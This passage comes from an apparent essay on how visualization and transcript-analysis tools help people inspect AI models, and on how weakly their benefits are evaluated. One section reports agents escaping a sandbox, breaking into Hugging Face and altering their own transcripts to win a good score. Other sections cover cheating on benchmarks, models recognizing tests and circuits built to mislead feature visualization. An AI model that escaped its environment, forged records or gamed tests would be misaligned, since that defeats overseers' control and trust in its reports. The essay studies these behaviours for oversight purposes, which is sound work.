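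A broader survey found a similar preference for opinions and observations over measurement. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) collected 121 papers published in visualization and HCI venues from 2012 to 2020, and coded 67 of them, which contain 71 experiments. A *human-centered* evaluation studies the person using the system, including their trust, effort and understanding, whereas an *algorithm-centered* one studies properties of the model, such as accuracy. Ninety percent of the papers had a qualitative evaluation, and 37% had quantitative human-centered measurements.

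Those shares come from a favourable selection, because Sperrle and colleagues excluded papers without user evaluations. They also included HCI papers, and Subramonyam and Hullman estimate that almost half of the sample studied explanation techniques in laboratory settings. The share with quantitative measurements is probably lower among VIS4ML tools in general.

Sperrle and colleagues give several reasons why better evaluation is difficult. A tool combines a model, an interface and a person, and a weakness in any one can hide strengths in the others. Some tools adapt to their user while the user adapts to them, so two participants may end up testing different systems. Users also differ in expertise and background, which makes results hard to repeat. Participants may also rate a tool highly because it is new or because they want to please the researchers, especially if they helped design it.

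*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), a review of 19 papers, found that evaluations tended to focus on isolated components, such as the robustness of the algorithm or the usefulness of the interface. A later workshop at IEEE VIS took up the same problem. Its report, *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos, Hullman and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes evaluating the components separately from evaluating the whole system, including both the human and the machine intelligence.

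Suppose a tool recommends doubtful labels for review, an expert corrects some of them, and the retrained model's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The recommendations may have been good, or the expert may have been good at spotting errors in any list. Correcting the same number of random labels might also have worked equally well. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the process twice, once with random recommendations and once with the tool's recommendations but automatic correction instead of the expert. Each extra condition takes more time from experts, who are usually scarce.

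The same difficulty arises in scalable oversight whenever a person judges an AI's work with the help of another AI. If the two do well together, the assisting AI may have done all the work, and the person may even have made the result worse.

### The 2026 survey and what it coded

Xing and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in July 2026. In their abstract, they report "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning and say they surveyed more than 200 papers, though they coded only 184. They chose these from 255 candidates, excluding, among others, empirical studies without a concrete system and papers in which nobody interacts with the machine learning process.

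They wanted to find out how people put their knowledge into machine learning through visual tools. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so they inferred it from what a tool displays, how the user can interact with it and what the user does as a result. They turned this into 24 categories: nine about the machine learning, six about the visualization, six about interaction and three about actions. The six coders practised on ten papers over three rounds, then two coders worked independently on 41 papers and agreed 94.21% of the time. That rate isn't corrected for chance agreement, but the check was more thorough than in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey, where most papers had a single coder.

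*Action evidence* is the category closest to the question of merit. Xing and colleagues found that the tool itself supports a concrete action in 111 papers (60.3%). In another 23 (12.5%), the user acted outside the tool, usually by writing code or changing settings. In 22 (12.0%), an action was only envisioned, and 28 (15.2%) had none. In papers about steering the development of a model, the most common action was adjusting *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training.

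None of the 24 categories records whether an action improved anything. A developer who changes the learning rate after looking at a chart counts as having acted on an insight, even if the model gets worse. Xing and colleagues also didn't code how many people took part in an evaluation or what the tool was compared with. Their results are good evidence that researchers have built many ways for people to intervene and that published examples often show somebody intervening, but the word "merits" implies more than that.

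Xing and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in an appendix. They describe it as an open challenge to evaluate whether a tool that only explains a model improves later results, since any action happens elsewhere and perhaps days later. They also ask whether understanding without action is sometimes the right goal, for example in regulatory auditing. An auditor may have no authority to change the model, and the audit succeeds if its verdict is correct. For this purpose, it would have been most useful to record whether anybody checked the user's conclusion, but Xing and colleagues did not code that either.

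### A measure of what a display is worth

Xing and colleagues also rely on a theoretical argument. Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, proposed a way to weigh the benefit of a visualization against its cost. Min Chen is also an author of the 2026 survey. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2020) gives the formula as

benefit / cost = (alphabet compression − potential distortion) / cost.

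An *alphabet* is the set of all values that the data could take. Information theory measures its size in bits, and *n* equally likely values amount to log₂ *n* bits. *Alphabet compression* is the number of bits that a display removes. It counts as a benefit because a decision usually needs much less information than the data contain. *Potential distortion* is the penalty for misunderstanding, meaning the difference between the real data and what a viewer would reconstruct from the display. The usual way to calculate it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

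Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ (*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)),

where *p* is the true distribution of the data and *q* is the viewer's reconstruction. The result is zero if the two match and has no upper limit, which is why the 2020 paper looks for a bounded measure. A viewer who knows the data well usually suffers less distortion from the same picture.

The cost can include the computing, the viewer's mental effort and the consequences of errors, according to *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021), a later paper with the same main title. Chen and Golan suggest energy as the most general unit. Time is easier to picture, so the invented example below uses seconds.

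Suppose a training run has 1,024 equally likely possible results, which is 10 bits of information. A chart that reduces them to 8 equally likely patterns keeps 3 bits and removes 7. If the distortion is 2 bits and reading the chart takes 10 seconds, the ratio is (7 − 2) / 10, or 0.5 bits per second. A pass-or-fail statistic keeps 1 bit and removes 9, and reading it takes 5 seconds. If its distortion is 7 bits, its ratio is (9 − 7) / 5, or 0.4, which is worse than the chart's. If its distortion is 6 bits, its ratio is 0.6, which is better. Because one bit of distortion can reverse the ranking, the formula can't be used to choose between the displays until somebody measures its terms.

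Xing and colleagues apply the measure in words only. They describe developing a model as a search through an enormous space of possible programs, in which human knowledge narrows the search. In their view, summary statistics discard too much information too quickly, while reading the raw data takes too much effort. Visualization lies in between, and a combination of statistics, pictures, algorithms and interaction should give the best ratio. This is a plausible account of why visual tools might help, but they don't test it, because they don't estimate compression, distortion or cost for any of the 184 systems. They do cite work in which Tam and colleagues estimated how much human knowledge went into two machine learning projects, so some estimation is feasible.

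### Why two readings of one literature differ

The two surveys disagree less about the contents of the papers than about their value.

| | Subramonyam and Hullman | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers coded | 52 | 184 |
| Years searched | 2010–2022 | 2016–2025 |
| Venues | Eight conferences and journals | IEEE VIS |
| Somebody took an action | 27 (52%) | 134 (73%) |
| Action only suggested | 15 (29%) | 22 (12%) |
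| No action | 10 (19%) | 28 (15%) |
| Effect described or measured | 19 (37%) | Not coded |

The two surveys found similar shares of papers with no action but differed more in how many papers went beyond a suggestion. Differences in dates may explain part of this gap, because Xing and colleagues report that tools that let users act directly became more common, reaching roughly 65% of papers in 2022–2025. One survey's definitions may also be stricter than the other's, and nobody has applied both sets of definitions to the same papers.

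The two teams reached opposite conclusions mainly because they were looking for different things. Xing and colleagues wanted to know how human knowledge enters machine learning, and they treat each route they found as a sign of benefit. Subramonyam and Hullman wanted to know whether claims of benefit have support, so they give little weight to an action without a measured effect. Their survey is the better guide to whether the tools work, because only it recorded effects. It doesn't show that the tools fail, however. If a paper doesn't measure a tool's effect, the benefit could be large or absent. Xing and colleagues do not cite this earlier survey, so they leave its objections unanswered.

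### How the field defends its methods

Researchers who build these systems often hear the criticisms from reviewers. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, interviewed 24 researchers about the reviews they had received for 47 systems. They sorted 257 criticisms into 36 types, then asked 17 researchers how they would respond.

Wu and colleagues also examined 30 papers that presented visual analytics systems at IEEE VIS 2021, on subjects including sport, cities and machine learning. In 22 of the papers, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants. Twelve papers described how an imaginary user might use the system. Only three reported a controlled experiment against a baseline, with an average of 18 participants, and at most two of the 30 reported how well people performed a task. The evidence in VIS4ML papers is therefore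 much like that in the rest of visual analytics.

The most persuasive reply from the interviews is that a tool built for a particular group of experts may have no fair baseline, since other systems solve different problems and many are not publicly available. There are few standard datasets and tasks, and it is unclear which tasks would be fair to two very different tools. Observing a few real experts at work also shows what happens in a realistic setting, which an experiment with many students does not. Some interviewees added that a system built for a specific problem is not meant to generalize.

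This defence is stronger for a tool that helps football analysts than for one that helps people repair models. Machine learning has a measurable outcome, the model's performance on data it has not seen. There is often a natural baseline too, the same developer working with code and ordinary charts. For E3, that meant printing debugging values. A small trial could have given the tool to one group of developers, left another with their usual methods, and counted how many in each group found the fault.

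Two of the 17 interviewees conceded that stories about hypothetical users are not evaluation at all, and one conceded that favourable expert comments might be cherry-picked. Ten regarded evaluation as a grand challenge for the field. Interviewees suggested partial remedies, such as comparing a finished system with an early prototype or removing one component at a time. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through personal contacts and email. They interviewed only researchers and not the systems' intended users, though one interviewee remarked that many systems are never used because they are too complex.

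### What a design study can claim

A more fundamental defence is that these papers may not need to meet the standards of an experiment. Many VIS4ML papers resemble a *design study*, in which researchers analyse a real problem with experts, build a visualization to help solve it and reflect on what they learned. Meyer and Dykes (2019) argue in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* that researchers cannot reproduce such a study and should not try to. The researchers' own experience shapes both the problem and the solution, so even the same people might reach different interpretations a second time.

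Meyer and Dykes propose six criteria in place of reproducibility:

- *Informed*: the researchers know the existing designs, methods and theory.
- *Reflexive*: they examine how they influenced the study and how it influenced them.
- *Abundant*: they gather rich detail, hear many voices and try many designs.
- *Plausible*: their claims follow from the evidence and stay within its scope.
- *Resonant*: the work gives others ideas they can use.
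- *Transparent*: the report lets readers scrutinize what the researchers did.

Under these criteria, readers judge whether a lesson applies to their own situation. Meyer and Dykes give an example from their own field. Researchers working with neuroscientists read about a workshop method that had helped a team reach agreement with energy analysts. They recognized the same difficulty in their own project, tried the method and found that it worked.

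This is a sensible account of how designers learn from one another, and case reports serve that purpose well. They give less support to a claim that a tool makes models more accurate, because that claim is about an average effect. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that it may be premature to expect replication from exploratory work. They object that authors draw general conclusions from design studies, and citing earlier papers as proof of "great success" makes this worse.

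The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Meyer and Dykes's transparency criterion asks researchers to report errors, failures and dead ends, which is very close to Subramonyam and Hullman's fourth and seventh recommendations. Even a researcher who rejects controlled experiments on principle has no reason to leave out the 19 scenarios in which a tool did not help. But Meyer and Dykes doubt that the field is ready for their criteria, because visualization courses rarely teach the necessary methods and short papers leave little room for so much detail.

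Both standards are useful in AI oversight. An audit team that wants to improve its interface can learn a lot from a careful account of how three auditors used it and where they got stuck. But a verdict that a model has a hidden goal is a claim of fact, so two auditors who disagree about it can't both be right. Anyone who relies on that verdict needs to know how often the method gives the right answer.

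## How practitioners use these tools at work

Most VIS4ML tools are research prototypes, and their papers rarely record whether anyone kept using them after the project ended. A few companies have built such tools into the software their engineers use at work. Their experience can show whether busy people choose to open a tool, which a case report can't. But studies of practitioners give some reason to doubt that people who use these tools reach correct conclusions.

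### ActiVis at Facebook

Engineers at Facebook trained many of their models on FBLearner Flow, an internal platform where even people with little knowledge of machine learning could choose a ready-made workflow and fill in its settings. The platform then showed figures such as accuracy on a results page. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) added a link from this page to their tool, ActiVis. Once a developer had added three function calls to a model's code, anyone who trained the model could open ActiVis without writing code.

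The team spent twelve months on the design and consulted more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists. Their first version showed the activations of one example at a time, so users couldn't compare examples. The second showed every layer at once, which was too much to take in for a model with nearly 100 operations. Engineers usually cared about only a few layers, so the final version maps the whole architecture and shows activations only for the parts the user selects. It also shows a sample of about 1,000 examples by default, because training sets at Facebook could have billions of rows.

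Kahng and colleagues then watched three employees use ActiVis on their own text classifiers, in 60-minute sessions that included an interview and an introduction to the tool. Two of them, called Bob and Dave, valued being able to load their own test sentences, whose correct labels they already knew, such as "Let's take a cab", which should count as a sign that the writer needs transport. Bob also used the map to learn how his model handled its input. The third, Carol, noticed that some neurons never responded and that some very different texts produced similar activations, and decided to change the training settings.

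Kahng and colleagues do not report whether Carol's changes helped. The only model that improves in their paper belongs to Alice, a character in a scenario they wrote after talking to staff. They do not say how many people opened ActiVis or returned to it, and they leave a long-term study of its effect on training for later. "Deployed" here therefore means only that the tool was available to Facebook's engineers, not that they used it regularly.

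Bob and Dave could judge what they saw because they knew what the model should do with each sentence. An auditor looking for an unknown fault lacks that advantage. One engineer asked for a feature that would suggest interesting groups of examples, which is closer to what an auditor needs, but Kahng and colleagues also left that for later.

### Google's tools, from network diagrams to chatbot answers

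Google distributed its tools more widely. The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer came with TensorFlow, the company's open-source machine learning library, so anyone who installed the library could use it. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*. A plain drawing of a network's operations is a tangle of lines, so the tool moves minor operations to the side and groups the rest into boxes, based on the names developers gave to parts of their code. Users can open a box to see its contents, and repeated structures share a colour.

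Users told Wongsuphasawat and colleagues that the diagrams helped them understand, debug and share the structure of their models. This modest claim is easy to believe because anyone can compare a diagram with the code. But the diagram looks the same before and after training, so it does not show what a model has learned.

The What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues presented in 2019, is meant to let people test a model's learned behaviour with little or no programming. A user can change one value in an example, such as a loan applicant's income, and run the model again. The tool can also find the most similar example that received a different prediction, and compare error rates between groups of people. Wexler and colleagues report on its use at several organizations. These accounts are more realistic than a laboratory demonstration, but they are case reports that the tool's makers chose.

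The best usage figures come from LLM Comparator, a tool presented in 2024. Minsuk Kahng, who had led the work on ActiVis, built it with colleagues at Google. Google's developers often evaluate a new language model by giving it and an older one the same prompts and having another language model judge which answer is better. The judge produces a score and a written reason for each pair of answers. LLM Comparator lists the prompts and answers next to charts of the scores, shows the kinds of prompt on which each model wins, and groups similar reasons.

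In the first three months after LLM Comparator was announced inside Google, more than 400 people used it to analyse over 1,000 comparisons. That is an average of two or three each, so some people probably returned, though a small group may have done most of the work. Kahng and colleagues also observed six users. Some read individual examples first and looked for patterns later, some tested suspicions from earlier work, and others started with the judge's grouped reasons and then read the answers.

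These figures are good evidence that the tool fits the developers' work, but they don't show whether the developers chose the better model. If the judge rates longer answers higher whatever their quality, its scores and reasons will both be biased towards the wordier model, and all 400 users will see the same misleading charts. Reading the answers before the reasons is probably safer, as in the DECODE sessions.

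### What data scientists misread

Few studies have checked whether practitioners understand the displays they use. The best known is *Interpreting Interpretability*, which Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues published in 2020. They observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools and then surveyed 197 more.

One of the tools was an implementation of *generalized additive models*. In its basic form, such a model computes a score by adding a separate contribution from each feature:

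score = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Because the contributions are separate, the tool can draw each one as a curve, and the curves are the model itself. The other tool, SHAP, explains the predictions of a model that may be far too complicated to draw. It divides a single prediction among the features,

prediction = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ,

where *φ*₀ is the model's average prediction and each other *φ* is one feature's share of the difference. If a model gives people a 24% chance of a high income on average and gives one person 60%, the shares for that person's age, education and so on add up to 36 percentage points.

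Kaur and colleagues gave the participants a dataset with common problems, such as missing ages filled in with the average age. On a chart, this can appear as an odd jump at that age. A careful reader would investigate the jump, but readers can also easily invent a reason why people of that age would earn more.

"Interpreting Interpretability" (Kaur et al., 2020) reports that the data scientists in its study over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took a tool's public availability as a reason to believe its output. When people treat adoption as a sign of quality, wide use can increase trust in a tool without any improvement in its explanations.

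The participants were working with somebody else's data and might have spotted more problems in a dataset they knew well. But they were professionals, and the charts were far simpler than a map of sparse autoencoder features. I expect an auditor without special training would have at least as much trouble with the features.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 industry practitioners, and their findings explain some of the demand for tools that people do not fully understand. The researchers distinguish people who build models, people who look for problems in them and people who use the results. Much of the interpretation took place in exchanges between these groups. A builder might show a product manager a chart to compare their ideas of how the model works, and the conversation could build trust between colleagues as well as in the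 model.

A chart can give two people something to discuss even if it explains the model badly. The discussion may bring out a mistaken assumption, but the chart can also persuade both people of the same wrong explanation. The interviews are a good source on how organizations use explanations, but they can't show which of these happened because nobody checked whether the explanations were correct.

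*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at individual reasoning. It describes a data scientist as collecting examples of a model's behaviour, grouping them, forming a hypothesis and testing it on further examples. This process resembles the loops in Sacha and colleagues' account of visual analytics. Cabrera and colleagues built a tool called AIFinnity and asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose between two image captioning models. The participants discovered varied behaviours and tested their ideas about them, and the tool's steps matched the way they reasoned. But there may be no single right choice between the models, so the study shows more about how people reach a conclusion than about how often they are right.

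### Reading agent transcripts with Docent and Transect

Much of the material that AI laboratories and the organizations evaluating their models analyze is now text written by agents. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, makes Docent, a widely known tool for analyzing this text. According to Transluce, Docent summarizes, groups and searches transcripts, and some customers also use it to monitor models during training.

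Docent first helps users define what they are looking for, which can be hard. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, the speaker notes that people disagree even about what counts as *sycophancy*, or flattering the user. Docent turns a rough description into detailed criteria, and a language model then applies them to every transcript.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes handing the analysis to a coding agent. The user asks a question, and the agent writes a plan of database queries and *reading steps*, in which a language model reads transcripts and answers questions about them. The user can inspect and approve each reading step before it runs, and the results link to the passages the model relied on. Transluce introduced these plans because coding agents make subtle mistakes, such as misreading data or picking examples that fit a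 story, and these mistakes don't show in the final answer.

In a demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test in which agents solve real programming problems. GPT-5.5 rated 200 successful runs from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour, and Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. That speed is useful if the aim is to find a few clear cases. To estimate how common cheating is, somebody would also have to read some of the low-rated runs, because any cheating that GPT-5.5 missed would be among them.

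Another Transluce example shows that reading transcripts can change how people interpret a score. GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

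Transluce concludes that time limits probably caused the drop. This is plausible, but the last comparison leaves out the tasks on which the newer model was slow, and that model may be worse at those tasks for other reasons. Running both models again with more time would settle whether time limits were the cause. Both examples also come from Docent's maker, and neither compares Docent with a person searching the logs using ordinary software.

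The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has released a more visual tool. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem that human attention is scarce. Its example is a single attempt by an agent to research and write a machine learning paper. The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, used tools 554 times and started 79 helper agents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all, or 16 weeks of full-time work.

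Transect places the whole run on a timeline. It takes some information directly from the log, such as messages from the human operator and the number of tokens used at each step. Language models add other information, such as the name of each phase of the work, by choosing from categories the user has defined. The reviewer can click on any label to open the passage behind it. In the example, the timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on practical operations and writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses.

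Pilditch and colleagues are unusually careful about what the labels mean. Several judge models can vote on a label, but they say that agreement does not show the label is correct. That would require comparing it with an expert's validated judgement. The labels for helper agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. The helpers generated 89% of the tokens in this run, so a reviewer who relied on those labels could misunderstand most of the work.

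Model-assisted analysis gives the analyst many choices, including the judge, the criteria and the length of passage to be judged. An analyst who keeps adjusting these may reach a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Transect therefore stores the settings with the results. This partly addresses the problem of "fishing" for results, but the record won't include attempts the analyst rejected unless the analyst saves them.

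*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that developers look at agents' logs while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. DQNViz does this for its "hesitating" pattern, which it defines with a formula so that a program can count the occurrences. Without such a test, a developer may find a fault in one version of an agent and miss the same fault in the next.

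### When the agents edit the evidence

Transcripts matter most after something has gone wrong, and an incident in July 2026 showed how fragile they can be. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes reports that staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, then spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts.

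METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages the agents had successfully altered. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The agents seem to have done this simply to get a good score. The earlier trust surveys had no category for this kind of tampering.

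A link from a summary to its source does not help if the source is false. Investigators need at least some records that the agent cannot change, such as logs stored on a separate computer. Even accurate records can leave out what an investigator needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily contain sufficient evidence.

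Henry concludes instead that the investigators should have been able to examine what the model computed. He searched METR's 91 pages and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not even question the main model involved. He is right that internal evidence might have helped, but he also accepts that current methods are immature for long agent runs, so it is uncertain how much they would have found. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

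Outside evaluators are slowly gaining more access to AI companies. In November 2026 Transluce agreed to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will examine how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (gaining a high score without doing the task as intended).

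### Reading internal activity at the laboratories

Anthropic already uses internal evidence when it tests models before release. Its *system cards*, the reports that AI developers publish about new models, describe a model's behaviour and, in some cases, its internal activity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, appeared to be perfectly behaved in Anthropic's misalignment tests but had recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognizing the tests, which the scores alone could not have shown.

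A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original numbers:

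*h* → description → *ĥ*.

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. A sparse autoencoder has the same overall design, but its middle is a list of features that somebody must then interpret, whereas the middle here is already text. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

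The text is easy to read, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages it to be faithful. The two copies could in principle converge on wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, which makes those particular findings credible. Someone who reads the descriptions without such checks is in much the same position as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, except that they are reading fluent sentences instead of charts.

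Researchers outside the laboratories can try some of these methods on open models through Neuronpedia, the public website that ConceptViz drew on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, published an improved way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers and put an interactive demonstration on the site, which makes it easier for others to test the method on new examples. The demonstration is evidence that researchers use Neuronpedia to share their work, but it doesn't show how often visitors interpret a feature correctly.

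Two of the leading interpretability teams have shifted towards more practical work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, saying that the team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

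Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic has to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The second is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to that thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

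According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on deployed models, which is the clearest sign so far that a frontier laboratory finds such methods useful outside research. Monitoring also changes the human role, because a person can look at only a small part of what a monitor continuously checks. Someone reviewing alarms sees what the monitor has flagged, whereas Bob at Facebook chose which sentences to examine.

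Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A justified alarm shows that a monitor can catch a problem, but it is much harder to learn from everyday use how many problems the monitor misses, because nobody has a list of them.

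## Controlled experiments on whether visual tools help people judge a model

Everyday use provides no list of problems to find, but an experimenter can create one by setting tasks with known answers, then compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Few VIS4ML papers do this, but researchers have run such experiments on several of the displays that VIS4ML tools rely on.

The tests measure whether a picture accurately shows what is in the data or the model, and whether people draw correct conclusions from it. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, since people can misread an accurate picture and can find a misleading one easy to read.

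### How t-SNE and UMAP can create clusters

Most of the maps in VIS4ML tools come from t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods try to keep points that are close together in the original data close together on the map. For every pair of points *i* and *j*, t-SNE computes a similarity *p*ᵢⱼ in the original data and a similarity *q*ᵢⱼ on the map. It scales both sets of similarities so that each sums to 1, then moves the points around to reduce

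Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log (*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Close neighbours have a large *p*, so the sum grows quickly if the map separates them. Distant points have a *p* near zero and add almost nothing, however far apart the map puts them. But because the map's similarities must sum to 1, t-SNE can raise them for neighbours only by lowering them for other pairs, which pushes those pairs apart. The map therefore typically shows compact clusters with wide gaps between them, and a reader can infer little from the width of a gap.

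The t-SNE method adjusts how it measures closeness to how crowded the data are around each point, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally dense. UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, and its maps have similar weaknesses. In 2016 Martin Wattenberg and others showed in Distill that t-SNE can draw distinct clumps from purely random points if the user chooses an unsuitable setting.

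Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026, first posted 2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, examined how visualization researchers use t-SNE and UMAP. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they concluded that the two methods work well for finding outliers, clusters and a point's neighbours, but not for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters or how well labelled classes separate. Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling (MDS) do better on those last four tasks. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and MDS tries to preserve the distances between all pairs of points.

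One of the user studies they rely on, by Xia and colleagues, supports this division. Participants identified clusters best on t-SNE and UMAP maps, but compared the distances between clusters more accurately on maps from methods such as PCA. The conclusion about outliers is less certain, because a t-SNE map does not always show how extreme an outlier is.

Jeon and colleagues then coded 136 visual analytics papers, 75 of which used t-SNE, and found that researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for both suitable and unsuitable tasks. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. In interviews with 12 practitioners, eight said they had tuned the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Three said they used UMAP because a less familiar method might draw criticism from reviewers. The hand-tuning these practitioners described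 is the "fishing" that respondents to the earlier trust questionnaire worried about.

The review shows that many papers risk error, but not how many of their conclusions are wrong, because Jeon and colleagues compared each method with its task and did not repeat any analysis. They also had to ignore the methods' settings, which nearly all the papers left out. About half the uses of PCA and MDS were also poorly matched to the task, so switching methods would not solve the problem.

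Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is even more common outside visualization. That is uncertain, because *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. However, these researchers often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, and confirmation requires a more reliable projection.

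Suppose an auditor collects a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers, and a UMAP map shows two separate clusters. The map exaggerates the gap between them, so the clusters are a reason to look further but don't establish that the model represents honesty very distinctly. A better test, which requires no map, is to train a simple classifier on the original activations and count its errors on new answers. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, advises users to check by experiment anything they notice on a UMAP map. Carter and colleagues ran such a check when they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a whale.

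### Saliency maps and the first sanity checks

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. These maps were among the most popular explanations of image classifiers in the 2010s. They look convincing when the coloured area covers the object, but a program with no information about the network can also pick out an object's outline.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and others tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains it should change completely. With some methods the maps barely changed, which showed that they depended mostly on the image. The test helped prompt work on more reliable methods, and it remains useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct explanation.

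### When a feature visualization shows the wrong thing

Feature visualization had no such test for several more years. Researchers treat the image it generates as showing what a chosen neuron or other unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether that image could be unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

Researchers built a network in which feature visualization misrepresents what a unit responds to. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that feature visualization produces, and added a new unit. When the classifier detects a photograph, it blocks the signal from the donut unit, and the new unit copies the feather unit. When it detects an artificial image, it blocks the feather signal instead,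 and the new unit copies the donut unit. Visualizing the new unit therefore shows a donut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole final layer, the network's accuracy on a standard test fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they added units that stay at zero for every ordinary image and respond only to the unusually strong activations that feature visualization produces. All 512 visualizations in one layer then looked almost the same, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

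This matters to auditors because a company could use the same trick to hide what its model does from a regulator. But people built these circuits on purpose, and the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training would produce them.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary network. If a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, then, the network processed generated and real cats about as differently as it would process photographs of a cat and a pizza.

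This is stronger evidence against the method than the deliberate trick, though it covers only the final-layer units of one older network. Harmless differences between the generated pictures and photographs, such as texture, might explain the mismatch. Geirhos and colleagues accept this explanation for the earliest layers, but the mismatch continues into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

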